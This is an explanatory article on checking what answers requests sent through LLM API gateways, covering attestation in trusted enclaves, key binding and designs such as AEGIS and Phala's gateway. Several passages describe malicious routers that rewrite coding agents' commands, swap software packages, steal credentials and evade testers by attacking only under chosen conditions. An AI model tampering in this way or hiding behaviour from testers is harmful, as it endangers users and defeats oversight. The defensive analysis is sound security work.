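# Verifiable AI outputs from API gateways to confidential inference

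## Why can a user of an AI API not check what answered?

Most software that uses a large language model reaches it through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The software sends text over the internet to a server, which runs the model on that text and sends text back. The user never sees the server or the model's weights, the billions of numbers that define the model.

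Many users do not deal with the company that runs the server either. They go through a gateway (sometimes called a router or relay), a service that forwards API requests to one of several model providers. The provider or machine that receives the forwarded request is the gateway's upstream. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each model vendor has its own API, keys and billing. A gateway is convenient because it replaces these with one key and one bill. Some gateways also charge less than the official price or offer models that customers cannot buy in their region.

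A newer kind of gateway runs inside protected hardware and returns signed evidence about how it handled each request. Following a request through a gateway that offers no such evidence shows why users need it.

### One request through an ordinary gateway

Suppose a clinic's software, the client, needs a summary of a patient's letter. The clinic has chosen Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. Meta made the model and published its weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run it, and several companies do. The clinic sends its request to a gateway and lets the gateway pick which company runs the model.

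The client opens an encrypted connection to the gateway using transport layer security (TLS), the protocol browsers use for secure websites. It then sends the model's name, the letter, any standing instructions, and settings such as which tools the model may use. This connection protects the data from eavesdroppers only as far as the gateway, which decrypts the request, checks the clinic's account and picks an upstream. The gateway then opens a second TLS connection and forwards the request with its own credential for that upstream. When the answer comes back over the second connection, the gateway decrypts it, records the number of tokens (the word fragments by which providers bill) and sends the answer to the clinic over the first.

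So the letter and the summary both exist in plain text on the gateway's machine. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes such a service as a machine-in-the-middle by design. The encryption is working, but TLS only assures the clinic that it is connected to the gateway, and the clinic learns nothing about the second connection. The operator could cut half the letter, send the rest to a smaller model or edit the summary, and the client would still receive a well-formed response with "Llama 3.3 70B" in the model field, which the gateway also fills in.

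Gateways openly do some of this as part of their normal service. OpenRouter, a large commercial gateway, says in its *Provider Routing* documentation that by default it weighs providers by measured price, speed and reliability, picks one partly at random, and tries another if the request fails. Providers may also run the same open-weight model at different levels of quantization, which means rounding its weights to fewer bits to save memory. Customers can filter by level, from 32 bits down to 4, and one of the options is "unknown". The gateway can also change the text. *Message Transforms* describes a feature that removes or truncates messages from the middle of an overlong prompt, and it is on by default for models with a context of 8,192 tokens or less. *Response Healing* describes an optional feature that repairs badly formed structured data before the client sees it. Customers can switch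 these features off and restrict a request to one provider and one quantization level, but they cannot independently check whether the gateway followed these instructions.

A dishonest operator can do more harm by attacking coding agents, which are programs that let a model run commands on a developer's computer. Xie and colleagues describe how the operator can rewrite a command on its way back from the model, or swap a software package for a malicious one with a nearly identical name. The operator can limit these attacks to chosen conditions so that testers don't see them, or simply collect passwords. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues of 428 routers, of which 9 (about 2 percent) injected malicious commands and 18 (about 4 percent) abused credentials in transit. Two routers adapted their evasion to circumstances,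 so passing a test is weak evidence that a router is safe. Even with an honest operator, a flaw in the gateway program LiteLLM could expose the credentials it manages.

Undisclosed changes to the service look more common and are harder to identify. Lin and colleagues tested ten commercial gateways from the outside and reported undisclosed model substitutions, lost conversation history and charges that differed from announced prices. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 20 gateways and to the official APIs of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. They flagged a difference in accuracy from the official API, for at least one of the two models, at seven of the ten gateways that charged less than the official price and at two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the gap between the price groups could be chance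 (p = 0.07). Five gateways reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests.

Even so, Wu and colleagues could not say which model had answered, because altered instructions, different settings or a stored answer can lower accuracy just as a cheaper model can. Their test can also miss substitutions. When they simulated a gateway that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with answers from the cheaper GPT-6 Luna, the test raised a flag in only 4 percent of runs. The clinic has only one summary to look at, without the researchers' official accounts and bank of selected questions, so it cannot tell which model answered either.

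### Four things a user may want to know

The clinic might want to know any of the following about its summary:

1. Nobody else read the letter.
2. Nobody altered the answer, or the request that produced it.
3. Llama 3.3 70B produced the answer, and not some smaller or modified model.
4. The model behaves as promised, for instance by summarising accurately and following its instructions.

The first is confidentiality. People can mean any of the other three by "verifiable output", and evidence for one of the four may not be evidence for the others. A gateway could store every message it handles and still return unaltered answers from the right model, and comparing answers would not reveal the stored copies. Conversely, a user's data may well stay private even when the user has to trust the model's owner about what is processing it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems*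 (2025), a white paper on running models in protected hardware, treats a check that the data reaches the AI system, rather than a deceptive program, as an optional addition to confidentiality.

An unaltered answer can also come from the wrong model. *AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes signed API responses, partly in reaction to an audit of unofficial "shadow" APIs. The signature ties each response to its request, so the client can detect later tampering. The paper states explicitly that the signature does not prove which weights ran, whether the service added a hidden prompt, or whether the answer is true. Even the right model can make mistakes. A summary that omits the patient's penicillin allergy is dangerous even if Llama 3.3 70B wrote all of it and nobody changed it afterwards.

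### Hashes and signatures

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, always produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing one comma in the patient's letter gives a completely different one. Cryptographers design these functions so that finding two inputs with the same hash is infeasible. Two people who each have a copy of Llama's weights, about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, can therefore check that their copies match by comparing 64 characters.

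A digital signature uses a pair of linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that message. The signature does not show that the message is true. If the gateway's operator holds the private key, a signature on the clinic's summary proves only that the operator signed it and that nobody has altered it since. Guan regards this limit as unavoidable when the signer is malicious. Protected hardware can help by keeping the private key where the operator cannot get at it.

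### Enclaves and attestation

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a region of memory or a whole virtual machine that the processor isolates from the machine's operator. Even the operating system and the hypervisor, the software that manages virtual machines, cannot read or change what is inside, though the operator can still shut the enclave down. The hardware also disables debugging tools that would let someone watch or alter the program. Intel and AMD build this isolation into server processors, and Nvidia's H100 extends it to the graphics processors that run models.

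If the clinic's gateway now runs in an enclave and the TLS connection ends there too, the operator's machine carries only encrypted data. But the clinic sees only a network address, so an operator could advertise an enclave while running the program on an ordinary server. Attestation gives the clinic proof that the program is running in an enclave.

As the enclave starts, the platform computes a hash, called the measurement, of the code and configuration loaded into it. Many systems do this in stages. *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the Internet Engineering Task Force's reference architecture for attestation, gives the example of a computer starting up, in which the built-in firmware measures the bootloader and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. The hardware puts the result into a data structure, called the quote, and signs it with a key that traces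 back to the manufacturer. The attestation is the signed statement that an enclave with this measurement is running. *RFC 9334* calls the quote "evidence", the manufacturer's backing for the signing key an "endorsement", and the measurement the checker expects a "reference value".

A genuine quote can still mislead, because anyone can copy it. The operator could save a quote while the proper program is running, replace the program, and then present the old quote. To prevent this, the client sends a nonce, a fresh random number, which the hardware must include in the quote. A matching nonce shows that the hardware signed the quote after the client chose the number, but the hardware may have collected the signed values earlier. A measurement, for example, may date from when the machine started.

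The nonce also doesn't stop an operator who runs the proper program in one place and handles the clinic's connection in another. The operator could pass the clinic's nonce to the real enclave, collect a fresh quote, and present it from an unprotected server. Key binding prevents this. The enclave creates a key pair whose private half never leaves it, and the quote contains a hash of the public half. If the clinic's live connection uses that key, the clinic must be connected to the attested enclave.

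In the example, let m, n and h be the measurement, nonce and key hash in the quote. Let m₀ be the measurement that the clinic expects, n₀ the nonce it sent, and k the public key on its live connection, with H standing for the hash function. Once the clinic has traced the signature to the manufacturer, it accepts the quote only if

m = m₀, n = n₀ and h = H(k).

Xie and colleagues' client makes these comparisons, using a hash of the connection's certificate as h. It also rejects an enclave in debugging mode.

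### Where the expected measurement comes from

The clinic still has to find m₀. If it copies the value from the operator's website, it can learn from a match only that the operator is running the program it meant to run, not what that program does.

A reproducible build links the measurement to source code that people can read. Under the standard definition in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the program bit for bit. The clinic, or someone it trusts, can then compile the gateway's public source, compute the measurement and check that it matches the reported one. Several parties can do this independently, and OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* notes that a result that differs from the others is suspect.

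Existing systems that let users check what answered can still require them to trust the cloud provider. In *Mind the Trust Gap*, Biderman, Narayan and Ré describe a prototype they built, in which a client checks attestations from an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100 before chatting with an open-weight model. The client compares the enclave's measurement with a value the team published. But the prototype ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, with closed-source code in the virtual machine, and the team conceded that users therefore had to trust Azure.

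Even with a perfect rebuild, attestation in any system of this kind identifies the code but does not show that the code is good. Xie and colleagues write that it "proves code identity, not benignity". For example, the gateway's public source could contain a rule that sends requests for Llama 3.3 70B to an 8-billion-parameter model at busy times and leaves the label unchanged. The program would still compile to the expected measurement, the hardware would sign a valid quote, and every check above would succeed. The clinic is protected only if somebody reads the source and objects to the rule.

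How realistic it is to audit a gateway depends a good deal on how much code there is to read. Xie and colleagues cut the part of their gateway that handles plain text to 851 lines. They then planted ten violations of its security rules and asked two commercially available coding agents to audit the code. One found eight and the other found all ten. That is encouraging, but only for a very small program with planted faults. A gateway that also converts formats, rewrites prompts and manages accounts inside the enclave has far more code to audit.

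The clinic also has to trust the companies that make the chips, because anyone who obtains a signing key can forge quotes. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge this need to trust Nvidia and AMD. The clinic's check has so far covered only the gateway. Llama runs on a different machine, with its own software and its own copy of the weights, and the gateway's measurement covers neither.

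## Where does the protected hardware sit between the user and the model?

The gateway's machine and the model's often belong to different companies, and either can be an enclave. Services that offered private or verifiable AI in 2026 used three main arrangements:

- an attested gateway that forwards requests to an ordinary provider, such as OpenAI;
- an attested gateway that forwards requests to models running in enclaves;
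- a reseller without attestation, which passes on prompts that the user has encrypted for somebody else's enclave.

The table below follows the clinic's letter through each of them and includes the ordinary gateway for comparison. The reseller has two rows because some resellers also sell enclave-hosted models to customers who don't encrypt their prompts.

| Arrangement | Who handles the letter in plain text | What the hardware attests | What the clinic takes on trust |
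|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gateway and provider | Gateway's servers, provider's servers | Nothing | Both operators |
| Attested gateway, ordinary provider | Gateway's enclave, provider's servers | The gateway | The provider, and the web certificate that identifies it |
| Attested gateway, model in an enclave | Gateway's enclave, provider's enclave | The gateway and some part of the provider's system | Whatever the provider's evidence leaves out, often the weights |
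| Reseller, prompt not encrypted for the enclave | Reseller's servers, provider's enclave | Some part of the provider's system | The reseller, and the gaps in the provider's evidence |
| Reseller, prompt encrypted for the enclave | Provider's enclave | Some part of the provider's system | The reseller's handling of anything outside the encryption, and the gaps in the provider's evidence |

### An attested gateway in front of an ordinary provider

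OpenGradient runs a gateway to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and ByteDance. The gateway runs in AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's system for isolating a virtual machine from the server that hosts it. According to OpenGradient's description of the public code, the enclave terminates the client's TLS connection, routes the request with LangChain (a library that presents different vendors' models through one interface), calls the provider's ordinary API and signs the answer. The enclave creates the signing key when it starts.

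A more private version, which OpenGradient's *Private LLM Inference* describes, puts another machine, the relay, in front of the gateway. The client encrypts its request to the enclave's key and sends it to the relay, which forwards the ciphertext and pays the gateway. OpenGradient divides the information as follows:

| Party | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Relay | Client's network address, encrypted request, chosen enclave | Prompt and answer |
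| Gateway's enclave | Prompt and answer, relay's network address | Client's network address and identity |
| Model provider | Prompt and answer, enclave's network address | Client's network address and identity |

The split hides who is asking only if the operators of the relay and the gateway don't pool their records. A letter with the patient's name in it identifies the patient, whatever address it came from. The last row is the important one for verification, because the provider reads the prompt and writes the answer on its own unattested servers.

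A successful check does not prove that the prompt the client encrypted is the one that was answered, although OpenGradient lists this among the things it proves. The enclave signs a hash of the request it received. Confirming that the gateway then forwarded the same request requires inspecting the gateway's code, and the signature doesn't verify what the provider did next. If the provider ran a smaller model than the one the client named, the enclave would still sign the answer.

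The clinic can connect the signature to a provider such as OpenAI only through the web certificate that the provider's server presents to the enclave. Certificate authorities, the organisations that browsers trust to issue these certificates, give them to whoever controls a web address. A valid certificate shows that the enclave reached the provider's address, but it doesn't identify a model.

This arrangement is still worth having. Lin, Wu and their colleagues found the substitutions and inflated token counts at gateways, and an attested gateway running honest code prevents its operator from doing either. The clinic must then trust OpenAI about as much as if it had bought from OpenAI directly. Wu and colleagues compared gateways with the official APIs, so their test could not have shown whether a provider itself had changed the model.

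An enclave gateway can withhold a user's identity from an ordinary model provider, but the provider still has to read the prompt to answer it. Some advertising obscures this limit. In June 2026 NEAR AI (2026) announced access to ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview through its enclave gateway, and promised that model providers would not see users' data. The announcement's title does use the more accurate phrase "anonymous access". Closed models may eventually run in attested hardware too. Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* that OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference.

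### AEGIS: how little has to be inside the enclave?

AEGIS, which Xie and colleagues published in June 2026, also forwards requests to ordinary providers and runs on AWS Nitro Enclaves. Its design starts from a dilemma. If the operator puts the whole gateway into the enclave, the measurement identifies a large, frequently changing program that hardly any user can audit. If the operator attests only a side component, the rest of the gateway still reads everything and can rewrite it.

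In AEGIS, the enclave only terminates the client's TLS connection, passes requests and answers on unchanged, and holds the list of permitted destinations. The operator's ordinary server, the host, does everything else: it checks accounts, chooses among the operator's accounts with each provider, stores credentials and handles billing. The host and the enclave exchange 18 fields over two calls, and no field can carry a network address or any of the request's text.

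The clinic's letter would travel like this:

1. A small program on the clinic's own computer, the sidecar, checks the enclave's quote. If any check fails, it sends nothing.
2. If the checks pass, the sidecar sends the letter and the clinic's gateway credential over the encrypted connection to the enclave.
3. The enclave gives the host the credential and some labels, such as the model's name. The host replies with the name of a provider, the name of a routing policy p, and a credential for that provider.
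4. The enclave looks p up in a table Δ inside the measured program, which gives the destination d = Δ[p]. If p is not in the table, the request fails.
5. The enclave connects to d, checks the web certificate and forwards the request body byte for byte. It returns the answer in the same way as it arrives, and reports only token counts, status and timing to the host.

The table is part of the measured program, so an operator who added a destination would change the measurement, and the sidecar would refuse to send.

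Checking before sending matters most for coding agents, because an answer arrives in pieces and an agent may run a command from an early piece before the last one arrives. A signature over the whole answer comes too late to prevent this, but AEGIS's encrypted connection protects each piece separately. OpenGradient's Python client avoids the problem by holding the answer back until it has verified the signature, so the user loses the benefit of streaming.

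Xie and colleagues classify OpenGradient's gateway as one that clients verify only after releasing their data. The private version falls between verification before release and verification after. According to OpenGradient, the client encrypts its data to the enclave's registered key before sending it, but relies on a blockchain registry to have checked the attestation when the enclave joined.

#### What Xie and colleagues prove

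Let b be the request that the client sends and b′ the one that the provider receives. Let r be the answer that the provider returns and r′ the one that the client accepts. Xie and colleagues show that

Pr[b′ ≠ b or r′ ≠ r] ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + ε₃,

where ε₁ is the attacker's chance of making the enclave run its program incorrectly, and ε₂ and ε₃ are the chances of breaking the encrypted connections to the client and to the provider. With sound hardware and encryption, all three are negligible. The host can still make a request fail, but it can't get the client to accept an altered answer as a good one.

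The proof assumes that the program in the enclave passes text on unchanged. Tests and code review support that assumption, and the team leaves a machine-checked proof for later. Because r is whatever the provider returned, the inequality holds even if r came from the wrong model.

#### Attacks on the prototype

The team tried the four attacks on coding agents already described, from rewriting commands to collecting passwords. All four succeeded against the baseline, an ordinary gateway that handles plain text, but none succeeded against AEGIS.

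This is not very surprising, because all four attacks need the plain text and the host no longer has it. The comparison is mainly evidence that the prototype follows its design. Harder tests manipulated what the host still controls. When the host named an unknown routing policy, the enclave refused the request. When an upstream server tried to redirect a request to an attacker's address, the enclave did not follow the redirect. When the host's records named a different model from the one in the client's request, the enclave forwarded the request unchanged. So the host can't downgrade the clinic's model by editing the request, though it still chooses the provider account.

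By a broader count, the 851 lines that handle plain text become 1,236, and OpenGradient's gateway has 10,434. Two coding agents audited the code. Anthropic's Claude Code caught every planted violation, OpenAI's Codex missed two, and neither raised a false alarm on the clean code. One of the faults Codex missed let the host control the model named in the request. An operator who wanted to substitute models would plant that kind of fault, and a user who relied on Codex alone could have approved the program.

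Relaying requests through an enclave adds little delay. AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, and the same relay running outside an enclave added 3.7. The delay grew to 183 milliseconds for a 4-megabyte request, such as one with images. Requests to real providers typically took about a second.

#### The honest provider

Xie and colleagues assume that the provider and the model are honest, so AEGIS does not defend against a provider that serves a smaller model or a model that issues a harmful command on its own. The enclave also accepts any valid certificate for the provider's web address, without checking for the provider's own key. An attacker who compromised a certificate authority could obtain a false certificate and pose as the provider. Building the provider's key into the measured program would prevent this, but requests would then fail after every routine key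 change until the operator rebuilt the program and published a new measurement.

How much the assumption covers depends on who the "provider" is. The team connected AEGIS to three services, including OpenRouter, which is itself an ordinary gateway. A clinic that used this route would have strong evidence that its letter reached OpenRouter unaltered, but after that it would face the same uncertainty as with any ordinary gateway.

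AEGIS protects only the live connection, so the clinic also has nothing to show anyone afterwards. OpenGradient's signed answers, by contrast, can be checked later. Xie and colleagues suggest that operators who need later checks could add receipts.

### An attested gateway in front of models in enclaves

If the model also runs in an enclave, the evidence can extend past the gateway. Phala's *Private AI Gateway* (2026) describes a gateway that checks the upstream provider's attestation before forwarding anything, and ties the connection to a key verified by that check. If the proof is missing, the gateway refuses to forward the request. Afterwards, it signs a receipt that records the route. The request is in plain text inside the gateway's enclave and travels encrypted to the provider's enclave. There, Miller explains, a proxy decrypts it and passes it to the program that runs the model on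 the graphics processor.

At its best, this arrangement could prove that a known program on genuine hardware loaded a known set of weights and produced the clinic's summary. An ordinary provider leaves this unproven, and current services prove only part of it. Phala's *Trust Boundary* warns that the gateway's attestation doesn't independently cover every machine that runs a model, every link to a graphics processor or every set of weights. Some providers' evidence covers the machine that runs the model. For others it covers only a router or broker in front of that machine, so the clinic would have verified the gateway and the router or broker, but not the model. Phala also tells customers that the origin of the weights is "not generally proven".

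Coverage varies because the gateway combines systems from several companies that don't all prove the same things. Phala's *Private Inference* lists Tinfoil, NEAR AI, Privatemode, 0G, Fortanix and Chutes as upstreams, in addition to Phala's own machines.

Serving so many upstreams also requires a more flexible program than AEGIS. According to Dstack-TEE's *Private AI Gateway*, the guide to the gateway's public code, an operator with the administrator's credential can replace the list of upstreams while the gateway is running. The code supports a generic type of upstream that has no provider-specific verifier. It also lets operators add middleware, such as code for billing or rewriting requests, that sees the plain text. AEGIS users can read the permitted destinations in the audited source, whereas users of this gateway depend on its rules for accepting an upstream, the operator's settings,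 and the receipt's record of where the request went.

A single gateway can offer both arrangements. Phala's *Attested Routing* describes an earlier policy that let a request go to an unattested provider unless the customer had asked for an attested one. If the customer had, a request for Claude Sonnet 4.5 always failed because no attested upstream served it. Without that requirement, the gateway still issued a receipt. Phala has since required a verified upstream for every model on the service.

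NEAR AI Cloud likewise sells closed models alongside models in its own enclaves, which combine Intel processors with Nvidia graphics processors. Its instructions distinguish "private" from "anonymised" models, and it provides separate attestation reports for the gateway and for each enclave-hosted model. If the clinic used an open-weight model there, it could ask for both reports. The gateway's report alone would not establish that the model ran in an enclave. Even if the gateway checks the model's machine, the check may not be strict. *Is private inference real yet?*, an automated registry of such services, recorded in May 2026 that NEAR's gateway had begun to check each model's machine before using it, but without a list of approved software.

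### A reseller that passes on encrypted prompts

Venice sells access to models in enclaves that other companies run. Phala says it supplies the protected hardware, and NEAR AI also names Venice as a customer. Venice's own servers are not attested, so what Venice can learn or change depends on which of two modes the customer picks.

Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* explains that in the simpler mode, the prompt reaches Venice in plain text, as it would for any other model. Venice could therefore read or edit the prompt before the enclave received it. NanoGPT, another reseller, warns customers in *TEE Verification* that plain text may exist in gateways or proxies outside the enclave.

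In the end-to-end encrypted mode, the client obtains the enclave's public key and encrypts the prompt before sending it. Venice should then carry only ciphertext in both directions. If the encryption is sound, nobody needs to attest Venice's servers, because they can't read the messages or control the effect of any change they make to them. The strongest possible proof is the same as for an attested gateway in front of an enclave, but one fewer machine has access to the plaintext.

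The client gets both the key and the attestation through Venice. Venice's sample code checks the nonce and a field named "verified", which Venice's server fills in, and then encrypts to whatever key came with them. Someone who controls that server could supply their own key and set the field to true. Venice advises customers to check the hardware's quote themselves in production. If the clinic skips that check, it is still trusting the reseller.

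The reseller also sees some unencrypted information, such as the model's name. The sample code encrypts only messages from the user and the system, so if the clinic asked a follow-up question and included the model's earlier summary, Venice would receive that summary in plain text. The key for encrypting the answer is also sent unencrypted, and Miller describes a reported flaw that would let Venice replace the key and read the answers.

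A customer can sometimes bypass the reseller. The open-source client teep uses end-to-end encryption for Venice, but it can also connect to NEAR AI through the attested gateway or connect directly to the enclave that runs a particular NEAR model.

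## How does a client check the gateway before sending a prompt?

Suppose the clinic reaches Llama through Phala's gateway, which runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel's TDX. The clinic's software has to finish its checks before it sends the letter, because a check that fails afterwards can't undo the disclosure. The three comparisons given earlier (m = m₀, n = n₀ and h = H(k)) are still the core of the procedure, but there are more steps because a real attestation report contains several keys and measurements.

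### Working through an attestation report

The client generates 32 random bytes, the nonce, and asks the gateway for a report that includes them. Phala's *Attestation report* lists four items in the response: the quote, the gateway's public keys, the configuration file that specifies which programs to start, and a log of start-up events. The hardware signs only the quote, so the other items are unproven until the client has connected them to it.

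Leaving out the nonce can let an attacker reuse an old attestation report. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a system in which Meta summarises WhatsApp messages inside enclaves. Before launch, the system's attestation reports contained no random value from the client. An attacker who broke into an enclave once could have saved its report and TLS keys, then used them indefinitely on a fake server. Meta now includes a random value from each client's connection in the report.

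#### The signature on the quote

In TDX, a small Intel program called the quoting enclave signs the quote with a key whose certificate chain leads back to Intel. The client verifies that chain against data it downloads from Intel, including lists of revoked certificates and outdated firmware versions. The client should also refuse an enclave in debugging mode. The open-source client *Teep* (2026) treats each of these as a separate check. It has 29 checks, plus 13 more for an attested gateway.

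Software that verifies quotes can omit one of these checks without the user noticing. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Phala/Dcap-Qvl package* (2026) reports that a JavaScript library for checking quotes downloaded Intel's signed description of the genuine quoting enclave but never verified its signature, so applications using the library could not confirm that Intel's enclave had signed the quote. WhatsApp's client similarly accepted the patch level that the firmware reported about itself, which an attacker who had compromised old firmware could have falsified. The client now uses the signed patch level in AMD's certificate.

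Who runs the check also matters. The sample code in Phala's *Verifying attestation* sends the quote to Phala's own verification service, though the guide also mentions a local library. A clinic that used the service would be relying on the vendor to check itself. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes two other arrangements, for customers who rent enclaves that run Cohere's models. On AMD processors, the customer's program challenges the enclave and examines the CPU evidence itself. On Intel processors, Intel's attestation service examines the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the customer's program then verifies. The customer already has to trust Intel to make the processor, so relying on Intel's service seems to require less additional trust than relying on the operator.

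#### The gateway's keys

A quote has a field called the report data, which the program inside the enclave fills in. Phala's gateway uses it to commit to both the client's nonce and its keyset, a list of public keys for three purposes: TLS connections, encrypting prompts and signing receipts. If K is the keyset, the client computes

d = SHA-256(JCS(K)),

where JCS is a standard way of writing structured data so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It compares d with the digest in the report, and confirms that the quote's report data match K and the nonce it sent. An operator who slipped an extra key into the list would fail this check.

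The client also checks that the keyset has not expired. The keyset in Phala's current example expires on 21 November 2026. The example in an earlier version of the page, Phala's *Attestation Report*, set the expiry time to the largest number that fits in 64 bits, so that keyset would in effect never expire.

#### The software

TDX records its measurements in several registers. Phala assigns them as follows:

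| Register | What it covers |
|---|---|
| MRTD | Virtual firmware |
| RTMR0 | Hardware configuration, such as memory size |
| RTMR1 | Operating system kernel |
| RTMR2 | Kernel settings and the initial file system |
| RTMR3 | The application's configuration and other run-time information |

The four RTMR registers start at zero, and each start-up event changes a register's value. If R is the current value and e is the next event, the new value is

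R′ = SHA-384(R ‖ e),

where ‖ means joining the two strings. The client repeats this calculation over the event log and compares the result with the RTMR3 value in the quote. If somebody has deleted, added or reordered an event, the values won't match.

One event in the log records the compose hash, which is the hash of the application's configuration. The client hashes the configuration file from the report and checks that the two values match. The file lists each program package that the enclave will run, and Phala's *Chain of trust* requires it to identify each package by its hash. If the file used a label such as "latest" instead, the server that stores the packages could supply a different program without changing the compose hash.

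A matching measurement covers only what the system measured. Trail of Bits found that WhatsApp's enclaves read a configuration file after the measurement, so an insider at Meta could have used it to load malicious code without changing the attestation. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes the company's own system, which measures a whole machine at launch, before it has information about which programs the machine will run, so two programs on the same machine can have identical attestations.

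#### The release

The clinic has now shown that the report is fresh, genuine and consistent, but it still has no reason to trust the software the gateway is running. Before trusting it, the clinic has to find the compose hash on a list of approved releases obtained from somewhere other than the gateway.

The report includes a source repository address and a version number under the name `source_provenance`. But the gateway's program writes these labels, and a malicious program could copy them from a legitimate one. Phala's earlier instructions told production users to confirm that the labels matched the release they trusted. The current instructions tell them not to base trust on the labels, and to check the compose hash against an independent list instead.

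These checks don't take long. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) tested a gateway on AWS Nitro. In 95 percent of sessions, verifying the attestation took at most 4.8 milliseconds and setting up the encrypted session took at most 4.0 milliseconds. Teep, which also has to fetch the evidence over the internet, adds 200 to 500 milliseconds to the first request, then reuses the result for ten minutes.

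### Tying the check to the connection

A valid quote alone doesn't stop an attacker from reading the letter on an unprotected server and passing it on to the real enclave. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this an endpoint-substitution relay. The clinic would still receive a proper summary, so it wouldn't notice the attack.

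Key binding prevents this only if the client uses one of the keys bound to the quote. If the client fetches and checks a report, then sends the prompt over a separate, ordinary HTTPS connection, the check doesn't verify that connection. Lit Protocol's *Chain of trust* warns of the same problem when a client doesn't require the verified key for later connections.

There are three common ways to make the link:

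| Method | How it works | What an ordinary OpenAI-compatible client would need |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation inside the TLS handshake | The server presents its quote while the connection is being set up | A modified TLS library or certificate check |
| Pinning the TLS key | The client checks the report first, then accepts only a connection that uses the TLS key in it | Access to the server's TLS key, which code in a web page doesn't have |
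| Encrypting the prompt | The client encrypts the prompt to a key in the report, whatever connection carries it | Code to encrypt requests and decrypt answers |

#### Attestation inside the handshake

The first method looks the neatest, because one exchange sets up the connection and proves what is at the other end, but it has also had the most problems. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analyses two such protocols, Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed internet standard. Both replace the server's usual certificate with attestation evidence, so the client no longer checks whose server it has reached. An attacker could divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in an enclave, and could read the traffic after breaking into just one such enclave.

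Restoring the identity check does not prevent a separate relay attack. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that looks for attacks on models of protocols, to test seven ways of linking evidence to a handshake. These included using the client's nonce, the server's public key and combinations of the two, and all seven were insecure. The flaw received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, and one affected vendor, Privasys, moved to attestation after the handshake in September 2026.

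If the evidence includes the server's public key, an attacker who controls the network also needs the enclave's private key to carry out the relay attack. How serious this weakness is therefore depends on how the attacker could get that key. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that, under its assumptions, the attacker would have to attack the hardware physically. Sardar and Dubeyko's team considers other routes, such as faulty software or predictable random numbers. They point to a fault that could make some AMD Zen 5 processors return insufficiently random values, but they don't show that this exposed a key in any attestation system.

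The same team lists Meta's system as still vulnerable, even though Trail of Bits reported that the added random value had stopped replays. Both can be true because the random value prevents an attacker from reusing an old report, but an attacker with the private key could request a fresh one from the real enclave. Trail of Bits recommends attesting a value derived from the handshake, which would differ between the client's connection and the attacker's.

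#### Pinning the TLS key

Phala's keyset includes a hash of the gateway's TLS public key. Phala's *TypeScript SDK* describes a verifier that checks the attestation report, then opens a connection and compares the server's key with that hash. The verifier also runs the normal certificate check on the web address, so someone else could not impersonate the gateway just by running their own enclave. If the key differs or the keyset has expired, the verifier does not send the prompt.

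The clinic's programmers could keep requests in OpenAI's format, but they would have to send them through the verifier's connection. The verifier works in server-side JavaScript. In a browser, it can examine the report but can't detect which key the connection uses, so it can't enforce the match.

Pinning depends on the TLS key staying secret for as long as clients accept it. Gu and colleagues instead tie attestation to the temporary key that a server creates for each TLS connection. In their TLSLatch design, the enclave attests a hash of the temporary public key, and a small program on the client's computer holds back outgoing data until it has checked the attestation. Somebody who stole the server's long-term certificate key still couldn't read the request. The application and its TLS library stay unchanged, but the client has to install the extra program. The prototype's server ran on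 processors from the Chinese company Hygon, not on Intel's or AMD's.

#### Encrypting the prompt

The third method works even if the TLS connection ends at a load balancer or reseller outside the enclave. Phala encrypts selected fields of the request to a key in the gateway's keyset and leaves others, such as the model name, readable for routing and billing. Cohere instead encrypts the request with Oblivious HTTP, a protocol that lets intermediate servers forward data they can't read.

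The extra layer of encryption slows large requests. Gu and colleagues compared TLSLatch with Alibaba Cloud's system, which encrypts the data separately from TLS. For 64-megabyte requests, TLSLatch took between 44 and 82 percent less time, depending on the client's operating system. The difference might matter to a clinic that sends scans, but it matters little for one-page letters.

#### A verifier on the user's own computer

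Most programs that use OpenAI's format let the user choose where to send requests. A user can run a small proxy on the same computer and point the program at it without changing any code. Tinfoil (2026), which hosts models in enclaves, offers such a proxy. The proxy verifies the enclave, pins the key and forwards the requests, then checks again if the enclave changes its certificate. Phala and OpenGradient also provide local proxies, and teep works with several providers.

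This is probably the most practical option for the clinic. The proxy handles the letter in plain text, so the clinic has to trust the proxy's code, but that code runs on the clinic's own machine. The proxy protects only traffic that passes through it. Phala warns that an agent's tools, browser automation and usage reporting remain outside this protection.

### Where should the expected measurement come from?

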